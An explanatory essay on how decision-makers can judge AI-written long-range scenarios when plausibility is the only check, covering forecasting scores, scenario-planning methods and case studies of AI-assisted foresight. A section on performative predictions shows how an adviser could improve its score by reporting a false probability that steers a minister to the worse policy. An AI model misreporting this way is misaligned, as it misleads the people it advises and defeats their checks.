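# Judging AI-generated strategic scenarios when plausibility is the only available check

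## Why a long-range scenario is hard to check

Scenario planners prepare for an uncertain future by writing a few contrasting accounts of how things could develop and testing their plans against each one. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to the French government, the US military and the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, and then to the oil company Royal Dutch Shell in the 1970s. It has usually taken workshops and a lot of expert time. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can draft a scenario in minutes. Governments, companies and researchers now use such drafts, but they can rarely check one except by reading it and asking whether it sounds plausible.

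Suppose an energy minister receives an AI-written scenario in December 2026 that runs to 2041. In it, data centres push up demand for electricity, a neighbouring country delays a planned cable, and two cold winters expose how much the country depends on imported gas. In one branch, the government ordered a fleet of nuclear reactors at the end of 2026 and has steady power by 2041. In the other, it waited and pays for emergency gas. The reactor manufacturer will hold its price until the end of the month. The minister's officials read the scenario and find nothing wrong with it.

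The case is invented but close to reported events. In the Government Analysis Function's *How AI will reshape government analysis*, the head of a Cabinet Office foresight team cited a news story about a UK minister who used AI for policy advice, and supposed that senior leaders worldwide were probably experimenting with it too.

The minister is the principal, meaning the person or body that receives advice and must decide whether to act on it. The minister has received a scenario, which is a connected account of how a situation could develop over years, usually one of a set. The British government's current set on AI, in the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), has five, ranging from a slowdown in AI progress to a runaway take-off. A forecast, by contrast, states how likely a defined event is by a given date. Forethought, a research organisation that has sketched AI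 tools for both in *Design sketches* (2026), distinguishes between what will probably happen and what might happen. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports rely heavily on energy scenarios, describes scenarios in *Mitigation scenarios relevant for policymaking* as "neither predictions, projections nor forecasts" but plausible and internally consistent futures.

From here on, "plausibility" means a reader's judgement that something could happen, given what the reader knows, though scenario planners disagree about what the word should mean. A probability is a number from 0 to 1 for how likely something is. A reader can consistently find it plausible that the price of gas will double by 2035 and also plausible that it will halve, but can't consistently give each a probability of 70%, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can't add up to more than 1.

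### How a forecast gets its score

Anyone can grade a forecast once it resolves, meaning that events have shown whether it came true. The usual grade is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) describe it in *Forecasting Tournaments* as the official metric of a contest that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2013, with more than 200 questions on matters such as oil prices and changes of leadership. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% probability scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

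The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has probability q and reports p, their expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². The slope of this formula with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the expected score is lowest where p equals q. A forecaster who believes 70% and reports 70% has an expected score of 0.21. Reporting 100% to sound more decisive worsens it to 0.30.

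A 2022 forecasting tournament gathered predictions from 169 people, some of them domain experts and some "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier contests. One question was about an AI system reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. That happened in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters had given it a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Their Brier scores were (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95 and (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84, both close to the worst possible score of 1.

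Even so, one bad score doesn't prove bad judgement, because events that deserve a probability of 2.3% happen about once in 43 tries. Telling bad luck from bad judgement requires measuring calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, about a tenth of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 10% likely should occur. Measuring this takes many resolved forecasts. On four questions about AI progress in the same tournament, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and the experts gave them 24.6%. These low averages look more like a shared error than a single unlucky draw, though four questions on one trend are hardly independent.

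### Four obstacles to scoring a scenario

None of these methods helps the minister, most obviously because the outcome is too far away. As Forethought points out, nobody can check whether a scenario about 2030 was informative until 2030, and the minister's scenario runs to 2041. Governments struggle with much shorter delays. *How AI can transform policymaking* (Gilbert, 2026) describes a 2014 British probation reform that paid private companies according to how few offenders reoffended. The reoffending data took two years to arrive, and officials could not attribute the results to any one company. Ending the contracts early cost a further £467 million. Gilbert also describes policies where everyone responsible has moved on before anybody can tell whether the policy worked.

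The adviser's record on quicker questions can stand in for a check on a long-range scenario only if accuracy carries over from one to the other. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, warn that forecasters who are well calibrated on short, well-specified questions may be poorly calibrated on long, fuzzy ones. The 2022 tournament offers a little evidence on this. By the time it was first scored, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, and participants' accuracy on those had almost no correlation with their views on catastrophic risks this century. The accurate forecasters may still turn out to be better on the long questions, but a principal who looked for their long-run opinion as a group would not have found one.

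Even waiting until 2041 would not settle the matter, because much of the scenario depends on choices that nobody will make. If the minister orders the reactors, no one will observe what would have happened had the country waited. Babichenko's *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) formally models this problem, with a government whose decisions have visible results and an opposition whose rejected proposals have none. The government can always answer its critics by claiming that their plan would have gone worse. Published scenarios often assume particular choices too. The Government Office for Science left any policy intervention by the UK government out of its five futures so that departments could test policies against them. That is sensible for the purpose, but the assumption no longer holds once a department acts.

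Advice also affects which outcomes are observed, so a scoring rule can reward a dishonest forecast. An example in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) is easily adapted to the reactors. Suppose ordering them has a 50% chance of securing the country's supply, waiting has a 25% chance, and the minister will pick whichever option the adviser rates higher. If the adviser honestly reports 50% and 25%, the minister orders the reactors and the adviser's expected Brier score is 0.25. If the adviser instead reports 20% for the reactors and 25% for waiting, the minister waits, only the accurate 25% forecast is scored, and the expected score improves to about 0.19. The adviser gets a better score by steering the minister to the worse policy, and the false 20% is never tested because the reactors are never ordered.

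Vague wording also makes scenarios hard to check. They are full of sentences like "Tensions over gas supply may intensify in the early 2030s", and it is hard to think of anything that could happen in 2033 that would refute this one. Tetlock and colleagues note that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%, depending on context. They also list the defences forecasters use after a miss, such as saying that the event almost happened or will happen yet. A scenario writer hardly needs these defences, because wording this vague rarely produces a clear miss. In the Government Office for Science's "Open Frontier" future, AI progress slows, labour displacement is "considerable" and the economic uplift is "modest". Those words are adequate for a workshop, but to score them, someone would first have to choose an unemployment rate and a growth figure, and two careful people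 might choose differently.

The last obstacle is that a set of scenarios can be compared with only one actual outcome. The Government Office for Science built its original set in 2023 from five uncertainties with two extremes each, which makes 32 combinations. The team removed those it found implausible or incoherent, leaving 13, and experts voted for the final five. The office attaches no likelihoods to its scenarios and expects the real future to contain elements of each, so almost any 2030 will partly resemble at least one of them. Climate research has the same difficulty on a larger scale. The IPCC's fifth assessment alone covered 900 mitigation scenarios.

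Attaching probabilities to the scenarios would help only a little. If one adviser had given 40% to the scenario that came about and another had given it 10%, the outcome would favour the first adviser by four to one, which is as strongly as two heads in a row favour a two-headed coin over a fair one. A principal would want many more such outcomes before dismissing the second adviser, but each takes fifteen years, so the principal will not see enough of them.

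### What detail does to the odds

The minister cannot check the scenario against outcomes, so they judge it by how plausible it seems. But the qualities that make an account easy to believe can make it less likely to be true.

Suppose the scenario has ten steps, including demand rising as the utilities expect, the neighbour delaying the cable, and the first cold winter coming before new storage is ready. Each step looks solid and has an 80% chance of happening, given that all the earlier ones have happened. The probability that the whole scenario comes true as written is then 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. For the first five steps alone, it is about 33%. Even at 95% per step, a level of confidence few energy analysts would claim about the 2030s, the probability of all ten is only about 60%.

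Each detail added to a scenario lowers its probability or leaves it unchanged, but readers often feel that added detail makes the scenario more likely. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

The 11% is the probability of this exact sequence, though. A national power shortage in 2041 may be much more likely, since a reactor fault, a war or a failed grid upgrade could also cause one. A minister who rejected the scenario because the full story is improbable would also be making a mistake, since any detailed account of the next fifteen years is improbable. The minister needs the total probability of a shortage from all causes, and a single vivid scenario is a poor guide to it.

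### How a language model comes to write one

A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word, from those before it. It writes a scenario the same way, one piece at a time, based on the instructions and what it has already written. The result tends to be coherent and to resemble the energy strategies in its training data. Forethought sketches a more elaborate tool in which models play the governments and firms, and another model acts as "game master" and decides what follows from their moves. The system repeats the exercise hundreds of times and reports how often each ending occurred. These frequencies describe only the simulation, and if the game master model were wrong about gas markets, the same error would affect every run.

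Developers then train the model further, and one standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare alternative answers to the same request and mark which they prefer. The developers train a second model to predict those preferences, then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher predicted scores. When raters can check an answer, their preferences track correctness fairly well. But a rater who reads a scenario for 2041 knows no more about that year than the minister does, and can reward only visible qualities: clear structure, a sensible tone, and causes that seem to lead to effects. The model has therefore already been trained to pass part of the minister's check.

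That is a reason for suspicion but falls well short of proof. Raters may well prefer careful reasoning, which may well be more accurate. Developers can also train models directly on forecasting questions that have resolved, which Forethought considers a clearer path to improvement than anything available for scenarios. But people catch only the errors they can look up. Language models drafted most of the text of the RAND report by Sarma and colleagues. Its human reviewers checked the original sources and found that some plausible-sounding citations were wrong, including a few to papers that did not exist. Reviewers can't check a scenario's claims about the winter of 2034 this way, because there is no source to consult.

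### Accurate, or useful?

Many scenario planners would object that accuracy is the wrong test. Chermack and colleagues present scenario planning as a way to learn and make better decisions, not to predict, and they concede that the field lacks standard objective criteria for a scenario's quality. They summarise a case from NASA's Johnson Space Center, where a new director asked for a twenty-year strategy in 2005. A team from outside the leadership wrote three futures, one of which had the centre linking NASA with commercial and international partners. Many leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. At a retreat in 2006, they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own, closer to what they already believed. Yet the partnership idea stayed in discussion, and the centre later formed alliances with industry and created the post of chief technologist. This is an insider's account,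 and it cannot show what the centre would have done without the exercise. It does show experienced people rejecting as unrealistic something that later happened, since a commercial spacecraft first carried NASA astronauts in 2020.

Whether a scenario is accurate and whether it helps a decision are therefore separate questions. Checking accuracy requires comparing the scenario's statements with events, while checking usefulness requires comparing the decisions people make with and without it and judging which were better. That can be just as hard. A scenario may do well on one count and badly on the other. If reading about the two cold winters leads the minister to notice that the reactor contract has no exit clause, the scenario has helped, even if both winters turn out mild. If the minister signs because the story made a shortage in 2041 feel certain, the decision rests on a probability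 after all, but an unstated one that nobody can score.

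## What scenario planners mean by plausible

Many scenario planners would not mind that nobody can score the minister's scenario, because they ask whether a scenario is plausible and regard a probability as irrelevant or even harmful. Crawford, in *A Comprehensive Scenario Intervention Typology*, credits the practice largely to Herman Kahn, who was at RAND from 1948 to 1961, and Pierre Wack, who was at Shell from 1971 to 1982.

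Kahn wrote about nuclear war. Derbyshire (2017) explains in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* that the US military had to choose weapons that would take years to develop, without knowing what the world would be like by then or what the Soviet Union would build in response. There were no past cases to count to get a probability. Critics complained that invented futures could be divorced from reality and therefore dangerous. *Scenario Planning and Nanotechnological Futures* (2008) quotes an early reply that scenarios help in "stimulating and disciplining the imagination", and that anyone who finds one unrealistic should blame that scenario, not the method.

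Shell's forecasts were of little use when a trend broke. Its scenario team described an oil crisis before those of the 1970s, and Derbyshire credits this work with the company's decision to cut capacity while its rivals were stuck with too much. The team left out probabilities because people who saw a low one lost interest in examining that future, however damaging it could be. Wack wanted managers to "question their own model of reality", and they could use a low probability as an excuse not to. Much of this history comes from Michael Jefferson, a former chief economist of Shell, so it is an insider's account of a success. *Scenarios over 50 years* (2022), a recollection that also draws on work at Shell, calls the history of scenario use mixed.

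### Intuitive logics, step by step

Their work grew into a method called intuitive logics, which Chermack and colleagues describe as the standard one. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) divides the method into eight stages.

The planners first agree on a focal question. The minister's might be how the country can meet its demand for electricity until 2041. They then list driving forces, meaning anything that could affect the answer, such as data centres, electric heating, the price of gas and the neighbouring country's politics. In the third stage they group these forces into clusters and draw arrows from cause to effect, so that each cluster leads to one outcome. Data centres, heating and factory closures might all lead to "peak demand in 2041". The diagram does not yet show whether demand rises or falls.

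Plausibility comes in at the fourth stage, when the planners give each cluster two endings, the most extreme they still consider plausible. Peak demand might stay flat or double. Imports might flow freely or stop in cold weather. The planners then rank the clusters by how uncertain their endings are and how much they matter to the focal question. The top two, often called the critical uncertainties, become the axes of a two-by-two grid. In the last two stages, the planners describe the future in each corner of the grid and write a story of how the country got there.

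| | Peak demand stays flat | Peak demand doubles |
|---|---|---|
| **Imports flow freely** | Cheap power, and reactors nobody needs | Growth that depends on the neighbour's goodwill |
| **Imports stop in cold weather** | Tight winters that old gas plants can cover | The shortage in the minister's scenario |

Planners don't have to assign a probability at any stage. The four corners don't cover every outcome, since demand could rise by half and the neighbour could cut exports one winter in five. Planners don't expect 2041 to match any corner exactly, but they hope a plan that copes with all four will cope with most of what lies between them.

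### Two rival words

Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, traced the history of both words and found that planners had long treated them as an either/or choice. Derbyshire summarises their account as three "cultural clashes": qualitative work against quantitative, those who want to get close to prediction against those who think uncertainty rules it out, and art against science. Planners tend to prefer one word or the other depending on their side in these clashes. Ramírez and Selin want the field to combine the two, though they call their own proposals tentative. Derbyshire notes that the planner Millett already does so, using plausibility but then attaching subjective probabilities to the scenarios. Others ask forecasters about early events that would distinguish one scenario from another.

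The people who prefer plausibility do not agree on what it is. Urueña (2019), in *Understanding “plausibility”*, finds no consensus and distinguishes two uses of the word, to exclude some scenarios and to open people's minds to others. *Is There a Role for Qualitative Risk Assessment?* (2013) gives a very lenient definition: a claim is plausible if someone can construct a consistent argument for it, even if someone else can construct one against it. By that standard, it is plausible both that imports will stop in January 2035 and that they won't, and a language model will generate an argument for either on request.

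Wiek, Keeler and colleagues (2013), in *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, call a scenario sufficiently plausible when it has enough evidence behind it to count as "occurrable". They developed a set of indications for judging this and illustrated them with scenarios for Phoenix, Arizona. A careful planner therefore means more by "plausible" than that a text reads well, but a scenario can meet this standard without being likely.

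Long scenarios add a difficulty that Nordmann, in *(Im)Plausibility2*, calls "plausibility squared". The reader has to judge what would be plausible in a world that is only a plausible successor to ours. For instance, whether a parliament would approve reactors in 2035 depends on the mood of voters after a winter that has not happened.

### Checking a fluent scenario

CSPO's *Plausibility Project Workshop*, a project with roots at Arizona State University, describes plausibility as a "reasoned verdict" that people often reach with little reflection. A checklist at least slows the reader down. Here is a short invented scenario of the kind a language model writes in seconds:

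> By 2033, data centres have pushed evening electricity demand to a record. The neighbouring country, short of power itself, postpones the new cable, as it did in 2019. In January 2035, two weeks of freezing, windless weather force the government to pay factories to close. Parliament approves six reactors that summer, and the first is supplying power by 2040.

Wiek and colleagues' criterion that a scenario be "occurrable", or able to happen, is too general to apply to an AI-generated scenario without more specific tests. Derbyshire and colleagues used four statements to capture what researchers mean by plausible, drawing partly on Schmidt-Scheele's tests of how users judge energy scenarios.

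The first statement is that the outcome is compatible with the reader's prior knowledge and experience. The minister's officials have read many energy strategies and the model was trained on many, so the scenario will probably fit what the officials already know. But a reader's beliefs can be wrong. The leaders at NASA's Johnson Space Center rejected commercial spaceflight because it did not fit what they believed.

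The second is that the causal relationships leading to the outcome are coherent. The scenario passes because every event in it has a sensible cause, but so would a story in which high prices drive the data centres abroad, demand falls and the cable is hardly used. The third is that the outcome follows from an understandable and compelling story, which tests how well the scenario is written.

The fourth test is whether anything might block the outcome, and the scenario does poorly on it. It allows five years from the vote to the first power and doesn't mention that France's most recent reactor, Flamanville 3, took seventeen years from the start of construction to reach the grid. A fluent scenario can pass this test by leaving out the obstacles, and only a reader who already knows about them will object.

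Some tests are harder to pass by writing well. *Assessing the plausibility of unprecedented events* (2026) examines simulated month-long heatwaves in Western Europe that would beat existing records by around 5°C. It tests them for physical conformity, internal consistency and historical precedent. A reader can check only internal consistency from the text alone. For the scenario above, an engineer could run the two windless weeks through a model of the grid, and an official could look up whether the neighbour postponed the cable in 2019. The sentence about the postponement would read just as well if the AI had made it up. A real precedent would show that such delays happen, but not that another will happen.

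Without outside checks of this kind, it is hard to know how much weight to give a judgment of "plausible". *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) reports a similar problem with simulations that use language models to play people. Researchers support these simulations with human ratings of believability, but even experienced researchers struggle to say what the ratings are evidence for.

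### Shackle's potential surprise

Planners who reject probability can use a theory that the economist G. L. S. Shackle developed in the 1940s and 1950s. Shackle measured disbelief instead of belief. People rate an outcome by how surprised they would be if it happened while they still saw the world as they do now. The scale runs from zero, for an outcome that seems perfectly possible, to a maximum, for one that seems impossible.

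On a surprise scale of 0 to 10, the minister would give a zero both to the cable opening in 2034 and to a delay beyond 2037, because neither would be at all surprising. Both can get a zero even though only one can happen. Their probabilities, however, would have to add up to 100%, say 60% for opening on time and 40% for the delay. An official then points out that the neighbour could cancel the cable altogether. If the minister gives that a 20% chance, the other two probabilities must fall, for example to 48% and 32%. With surprise ratings, the cancellation might get a 2, and the other two outcomes would stay at zero.

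Derbyshire calls this the problem of additivity and thinks it rules out using probability for long-range questions, because nobody can list all the outcomes in advance. The usual answer is to add a catch-all category. If the minister had reserved 20% for "something else", the probability of cancellation could have come out of that share. Shackle replied that such a category merely admits that the list is incomplete. That is true, but admitting it seems better than ignoring it. And learning of a new way for the cable to fail should perhaps change how likely the minister thinks it is to open.

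Shackle's other argument concerns what he called crucial decisions, which cannot be repeated to learn how often they succeed. Shell could not cut its refining capacity a thousand times to see how often it worked, as one can toss a coin, because the first cut changed the circumstances for every later choice. Ordering a fleet of reactors is the same sort of decision. In Shackle's theory, the minister would pick out the gain and the loss from each option that most command attention, given their size and how surprising they would be, and then compare the pairs. For the reactors, these might be steady power through a hard winter and a fleet that is finished just as demand collapses. This method is probably close to how many people decide, but it gives a lot of influence to whoever describes the losses.

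The theory also treats detail very differently. The ten-step scenario had only an 11% chance of coming true as written. But if no step would surprise the minister once the earlier ones had happened, the whole story is unsurprising, however long it gets. Derbyshire cites the conjunction fallacy as evidence that people think in terms of plausibility. The evidence is convincing, but it is also a reason not to rely on plausibility, because it means a writer can make a scenario more plausible by adding things that may not happen.

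### Asking for surprises instead

Derbyshire has since come to doubt that the word "plausible" has the effect planners want. If it stretches people's thinking, people asked for plausible extremes should give wider ranges than people asked for probable ones. Derbyshire and colleagues tested this in 2021 with 264 people recruited online, all with degrees or equivalent qualifications. Each person studied cause-and-effect diagrams about Covid deaths in England and UK house prices, then gave a high and a low value for a date six or twelve months after the starting figure. The researchers asked some for "surprising" values, some for "plausible" ones and some for "probable" ones.

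The median house price at the start was £264,244. Among people who saw the simpler diagram, the average gap between the high and low values was about £174,000 for "surprising", £100,000 for "plausible" and £66,000 for "probable". With the more complex diagram, the gaps were about £213,000, £83,000 and £85,000. So "plausible" produced a slightly wider gap than "probable" with the simpler diagram, but not with the more complex one. For Covid deaths, the difference between "plausible" and "probable" was not statistically significant.

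The researchers therefore propose that planners ask for surprising values at the fourth stage. The support for this is uneven. In the Covid task, "surprising" produced by far the widest average range with the simpler diagram, but the answers varied so much that a few enormous ones may account for it. With the complex diagram, it produced a slightly narrower range than "plausible" did. The participants were non-experts who worked alone for about twenty minutes, whereas real exercises bring groups together for days. The experiment measured how wide the ranges were, not whether they contained the actual figures. A minister who asks an AI for surprising scenarios will consider more possibilities, but can no longer reject a scenario for being far-fetched.

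In a questionnaire at the end of the experiment, people who had worked with the word "plausible" and associated it with a compelling story also tended to associate it with coherent causes and a lack of obstacles. Their answers about strong evidence and likelihood formed a separate pattern. If other readers use the word this way, they can call an AI-generated scenario plausible without much evidence for it.

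### The case for probabilities

The minister still has to decide whether to sign the contract. Suppose the reactors would cost £20 billion more than waiting, but would prevent a shortage costing £100 billion. Judged by average cost, signing is worthwhile only if the chance of a shortage is above 20%. A plausible shortage could have a 5% chance or a 60% chance, and the minister should decide differently in each case. A minister who signs on these grounds is acting as though the chance were above 20%, even if nobody has written down a number.

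Leonard Savage built a general theory on this idea in the 1950s. He held that people's choices reveal subjective probabilities even where there are no past frequencies to count, and that these probabilities are a valid basis for decisions as long as they are consistent with one another. Economists largely adopted this view and Shackle's went out of fashion, partly because, according to Derbyshire, Shackle barely engaged with opponents. The experts who supply probabilities can also be tested. *The Scenario Culture* (Wheatcroft, Wynn and colleagues, 2019) describes a method by Roger Cooke that tests experts on past events whose outcomes they have not seen, and suggests that it could in theory extend to the probabilities of scenarios.

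The planners reply that consistency is too easy a standard, since probabilities can be consistent with one another and still have no evidence behind them. Derbyshire quotes Keynes, who thought there was "no scientific basis" for a probability about the price of copper twenty years ahead. A handful of scenarios also rarely covers all the possible outcomes, and Wheatcroft and colleagues, who are not opposed to using probabilities, agree that probabilities are ill-defined when some outcomes are left out. Britain's National Grid declines to assign probabilities to its energy scenarios. Planners can also point to Shell, where the numbers distracted people from the futures they most needed to examine.

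These replies are stronger against giving probabilities to whole scenarios than against giving one to the event that decides the matter. "A national power shortage before 2041" can be clearly defined even if nobody can list every route to it. The planners are right that the minister's figure would be partly a guess. But Derbyshire and colleagues note that risk analysts now often report a probability together with a judgement of how strong the supporting knowledge is, which seems a fair response to Keynes. Shell's experience is mainly a reason to discuss the scenarios before anyone mentions numbers.

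Scenarios can help people estimate how likely an event is. People tend to give "delayed for any reason" a lower probability than the sum of the probabilities they give to oversleeping, traffic and other specific causes. A minister who estimates the risk of a shortage without going through its causes may therefore put it too low. A vivid scenario about one cause can make the estimate too high, so the minister would need several scenarios about different causes.

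### Text, process and effect

Plausibility is only one of the qualities that planners look for. Wheatcroft and colleagues recommend that a scenario be plausible, distinctive, consistent, relevant and challenging. *Software-Engineering-as-an-Artifact* (2026) uses interviews with leading practitioners to assess two scenarios for the future of programming against a very similar list.

A reader can check consistency and distinctiveness from the text alone. The same is true of part of plausibility, since Wheatcroft and colleagues ask for a narrative that justifies each event. Software can check some of this. *Polyscene* (2026) reduces plausibility to three conditions: every action serves the goals of whoever takes it, every event connects causally to the rest of the story, and the plot does not loop. The conditions are only as good as the goals the analyst gives each character, and a story can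 meet all three without coming true. Fluent AI text should also do best on these criteria.

Other criteria concern how a scenario is made. Chermack and colleagues summarise a study that used transparency as one measure of the quality of climate scenarios at 24 large Australian companies. Most of the companies gave little detail about their methods or assumptions. With an AI draft, the minister would want to know which model wrote it, what instructions it was given and how many other drafts were discarded. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* lists further benefits of building scenarios, including learning from past experience and reconsidering policy assumptions. People get these benefits largely by taking part, so officials who receive a finished scenario are likely to miss most of them.

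Relevance and challenge depend on how a scenario affects its user. A scenario about imported gas may be relevant to one minister and useless to the next. Challenge is also in tension with the first test of plausibility, because a scenario has to depart from what officials already believe to challenge them, and they may then find it implausible. To find out whether a scenario changed anyone's mind, someone has to record what the officials expected before they read it and ask them again afterwards.

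## How AI-written scenarios are made and rated in practice

Two staff members at the OECD, which advises the governments of mostly rich countries, used AI to produce scenarios for upcoming strategy meetings because they had "minutes, not weeks". The OECD's *Instant Scenarios* (December 2023) gives their prompts so that other experienced planners can copy them.

The staff first defined the purpose of the exercise themselves and listed the decision-makers, partner organisations and outside forces that mattered. They then gave the model seven prompts. The first supplied this background. The next ones asked for the organisation's main objectives, for changes that "could plausibly disrupt" them, and for four contrasting stories with catchy names. The last two asked the model to turn the stories into strategic questions and a summary table. The staff asked for the most surprising changes in the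 wider world, much as Derbyshire and colleagues later recommended.

Their only check was to read the results themselves. They advise correcting each answer before sending the next prompt and looking for made-up facts and politically sensitive ideas. Their eight precautions include checking for bias, disclosing the use of AI, protecting confidential information and expecting lower quality. They thought the results might be good enough for informal discussion among critical colleagues, but not for official publications without a thorough review. They also note that "unbelievable things happen all the time", so seeming far-fetched is no reason to reject a draft.

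### Two companies and a Swedish city

Some organisations do more than read the draft. *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, by Ramírez, Lang and colleagues, describes a process that starts from a company's "ghost scenario", the future its managers assume without saying so. At Fazer, a Finnish food company, interviews with managers produced a list of 15 such assumptions. Twenty senior staff worked on eight of them at a two-day workshop in March 2024, and a month later the team had about six scenarios. At Unum, a British insurer, workshop groups received cards with opposing claims, such as AI creating skilled jobs or destroying jobs, and mapped the events that could lead to each outcome by 2040.

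Both companies used language models for research and for writing. Ramírez and colleagues write that the output is ultimately evaluated on its plausibility, and they concede that its judges may be biased or know too little. Fazer therefore asked outside experts to review the scenario descriptions and the underlying data. After asking a model to find sources, Unum read the original documents. Either check could catch an invented 2019 cable delay that the minister's officials would miss if they only read the text.

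Unum's check covered the research behind the scenarios. Afterwards, a model turned the finished scenarios into vivid stories about life in Britain in 2040, which can't be checked against any documents. Fazer gave its model short descriptions from the workshop and asked it to make them "more captivating". A more captivating version will seem more plausible to readers who associate plausibility with a compelling story, even though the evidence is the same. Fazer also asked the model why each future might not be plausible, which at least gives readers some objections to consider.

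*Co-Creating the Future with AI*, by Persson, Amann and colleagues, describes a workshop on the future of recycling in the Swedish city of Borås. Ten managers from the municipal energy and environmental company split into two groups, and each group chose one direction for each of seven themes, such as product design and energy prices. While the managers attended a presentation, a facilitator entered the choices into ChatGPT, which drafted scenarios set in 2045. The groups then discussed the drafts.

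The facilitators and managers revised the drafts together. In one scenario, ChatGPT had presented a development as good news that some of the managers considered bad, and this started a useful argument. Discussion is good at catching that sort of mistake, but it is less clear that it would catch a combination of trends that could not occur together. One group had chosen more complex materials and simpler waste sorting, and ChatGPT wrote a future with both.

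### Simulated experts and wargames

In these cases people still supplied most of the ideas, but *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) describes energy scenarios in which AI "experts" choose the main factors and pathways, given a shared briefing and a broad question. They work within established methods such as cross-impact balance, in which experts judge how strongly each development promotes or hinders the others and a program looks for combinations that fit together. The minister could have such a panel by the afternoon. But the program would test the scenarios only against the AI experts' own judgements. If one model played all the experts, their agreement would also mean little, because they would have the same gaps in knowledge.

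According to *Polyscene*, IBM's Scenario Planning Advisor, an older tool, scores each generated chain of events from estimated likelihoods and then groups the chains into scenarios. *Polyscene* adds that the field still has no criterion for when a generated chain of events counts as a scenario.

*Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (2026) relied partly on expert ratings. In it, 47 experts rated the plausibility of 100 generated wargame scenarios at an average of 8.1 out of 10. The averages ranged from 7.9 for asymmetric warfare, in which one side is much weaker, to 8.3 for conflict between great powers. The paper reports that every type of conflict exceeded the target of 8.0, but asymmetric warfare fell below it.

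Two other tests of the same system had firmer standards. In one, the researchers compared 500 of its rulings on historical wargames with those of three human adjudicators, and found it agreed with them about as well as human adjudicators agree with one another. In the other, the system played the enemy in 50 historical scenarios, and the researchers compared its moves with what the real adversary had done. Unlike a plausibility rating, this second test checks the system against real events. But a language model may have read how those conflicts went, so a close match would be weaker evidence about a war that has not happened.

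### Asking people for a number

Several research groups have collected plausibility ratings on a larger scale. In *Simulating Policy Impacts*, Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) wanted a quick first look at whether a law would reduce the harm that AI does in the news media. They had GPT-4 write short stories set in the United States in 2029, each showing one type of harm. GPT-4 then rewrote each story as if a law with the text of Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires transparency about AI-generated content, were in force.

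The researchers started with 50 types of harm and three pairs of stories for each. Two of them checked whether the stories showed the intended harm, and they dropped 11 types for which GPT-4 had failed to produce such stories, leaving 117 pairs. They recruited 234 people in the US through an online platform, and six people rated each pair. The survey defined plausibility as "being reasonable to conclude something may happen", and participants scored it from 1 to 5. The researchers gave no examples of what each score meant because they wanted people's own intuitions.

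The original stories averaged 3.94 for plausibility and 3.66 for severity of harm. When they were rewritten to include the law, average severity fell by 0.38 points, but plausibility fell by only 0.03. In one story, a reader called Mary can't get away from partisan news. In the rewritten version, labels on AI-generated articles lead her to look for opposing views by human writers, and she makes up her own mind. Raters thought this version much less severe. But GPT-4 wrote that outcome, and it could also have written a version in which Mary ignores the labels, which raters might have found just as plausible. Finding out whether labels work would require showing them to actual readers. The researchers present the method as a first step before experiments or pilot schemes.

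In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) asked workers to rate AI-written scenarios about their own jobs, which they know better than a general reader does. The researchers took 2,078 computer-based tasks from a US government database of occupations and had gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write up to five risks of using AI agents for each task. The resulting 8,356 short risk scenarios are much simpler than the minister's. Forty-five workers from ten occupations rated ten scenarios each, and the 450 ratings averaged 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility.

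The workers in each of the ten occupations all rated the same ten scenarios, so the ratings cover about 100 scenarios, or roughly 1% of the total. The researchers drew these scenarios at random within each occupation, so the average rating is a reasonable guide to how workers in those occupations would rate the rest. In a related project, *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) had AI agents look for long-range risks and collected evaluations from 290 domain experts. Few organisations could afford to consult that many experts on every draft.

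### Replacing the raters with a model

A model judge, a language model that rates another model's output, costs far less than a panel of people. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, needed one because they wanted to compare whole packages of policies. For political manipulation alone they had 31 possible measures, which can be combined in 2³¹, or about two billion, ways. Their search program repeatedly mixed and altered the best packages found so far. A model rewrote the stories with each package in place, and a model judge scored the result.

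Researchers need human ratings before they can validate a judge in this way. Barnett and colleagues used the 234 individual stories from the 2024 study to refine the judge's instructions until its scores followed the human scores more closely. The final instructions told OpenAI's o3-mini to imagine a panel of five people, including a venture capitalist and a worried parent, and to give a separate score for each person. The researchers could then pick the combination of imagined panellists that best matched the real raters. Finally, they tested the judge on 18 stories that 109 new people had rated.

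They measured agreement by correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relationship. The judge's correlation with people was lowest for plausibility, at 0.62, compared with 0.79 for severity and 0.71 for the number of people affected. The test was also small, with only 18 stories. If each story counts as one data point, the usual 95% confidence interval for the plausibility correlation runs from about 0.21 to 0.84.

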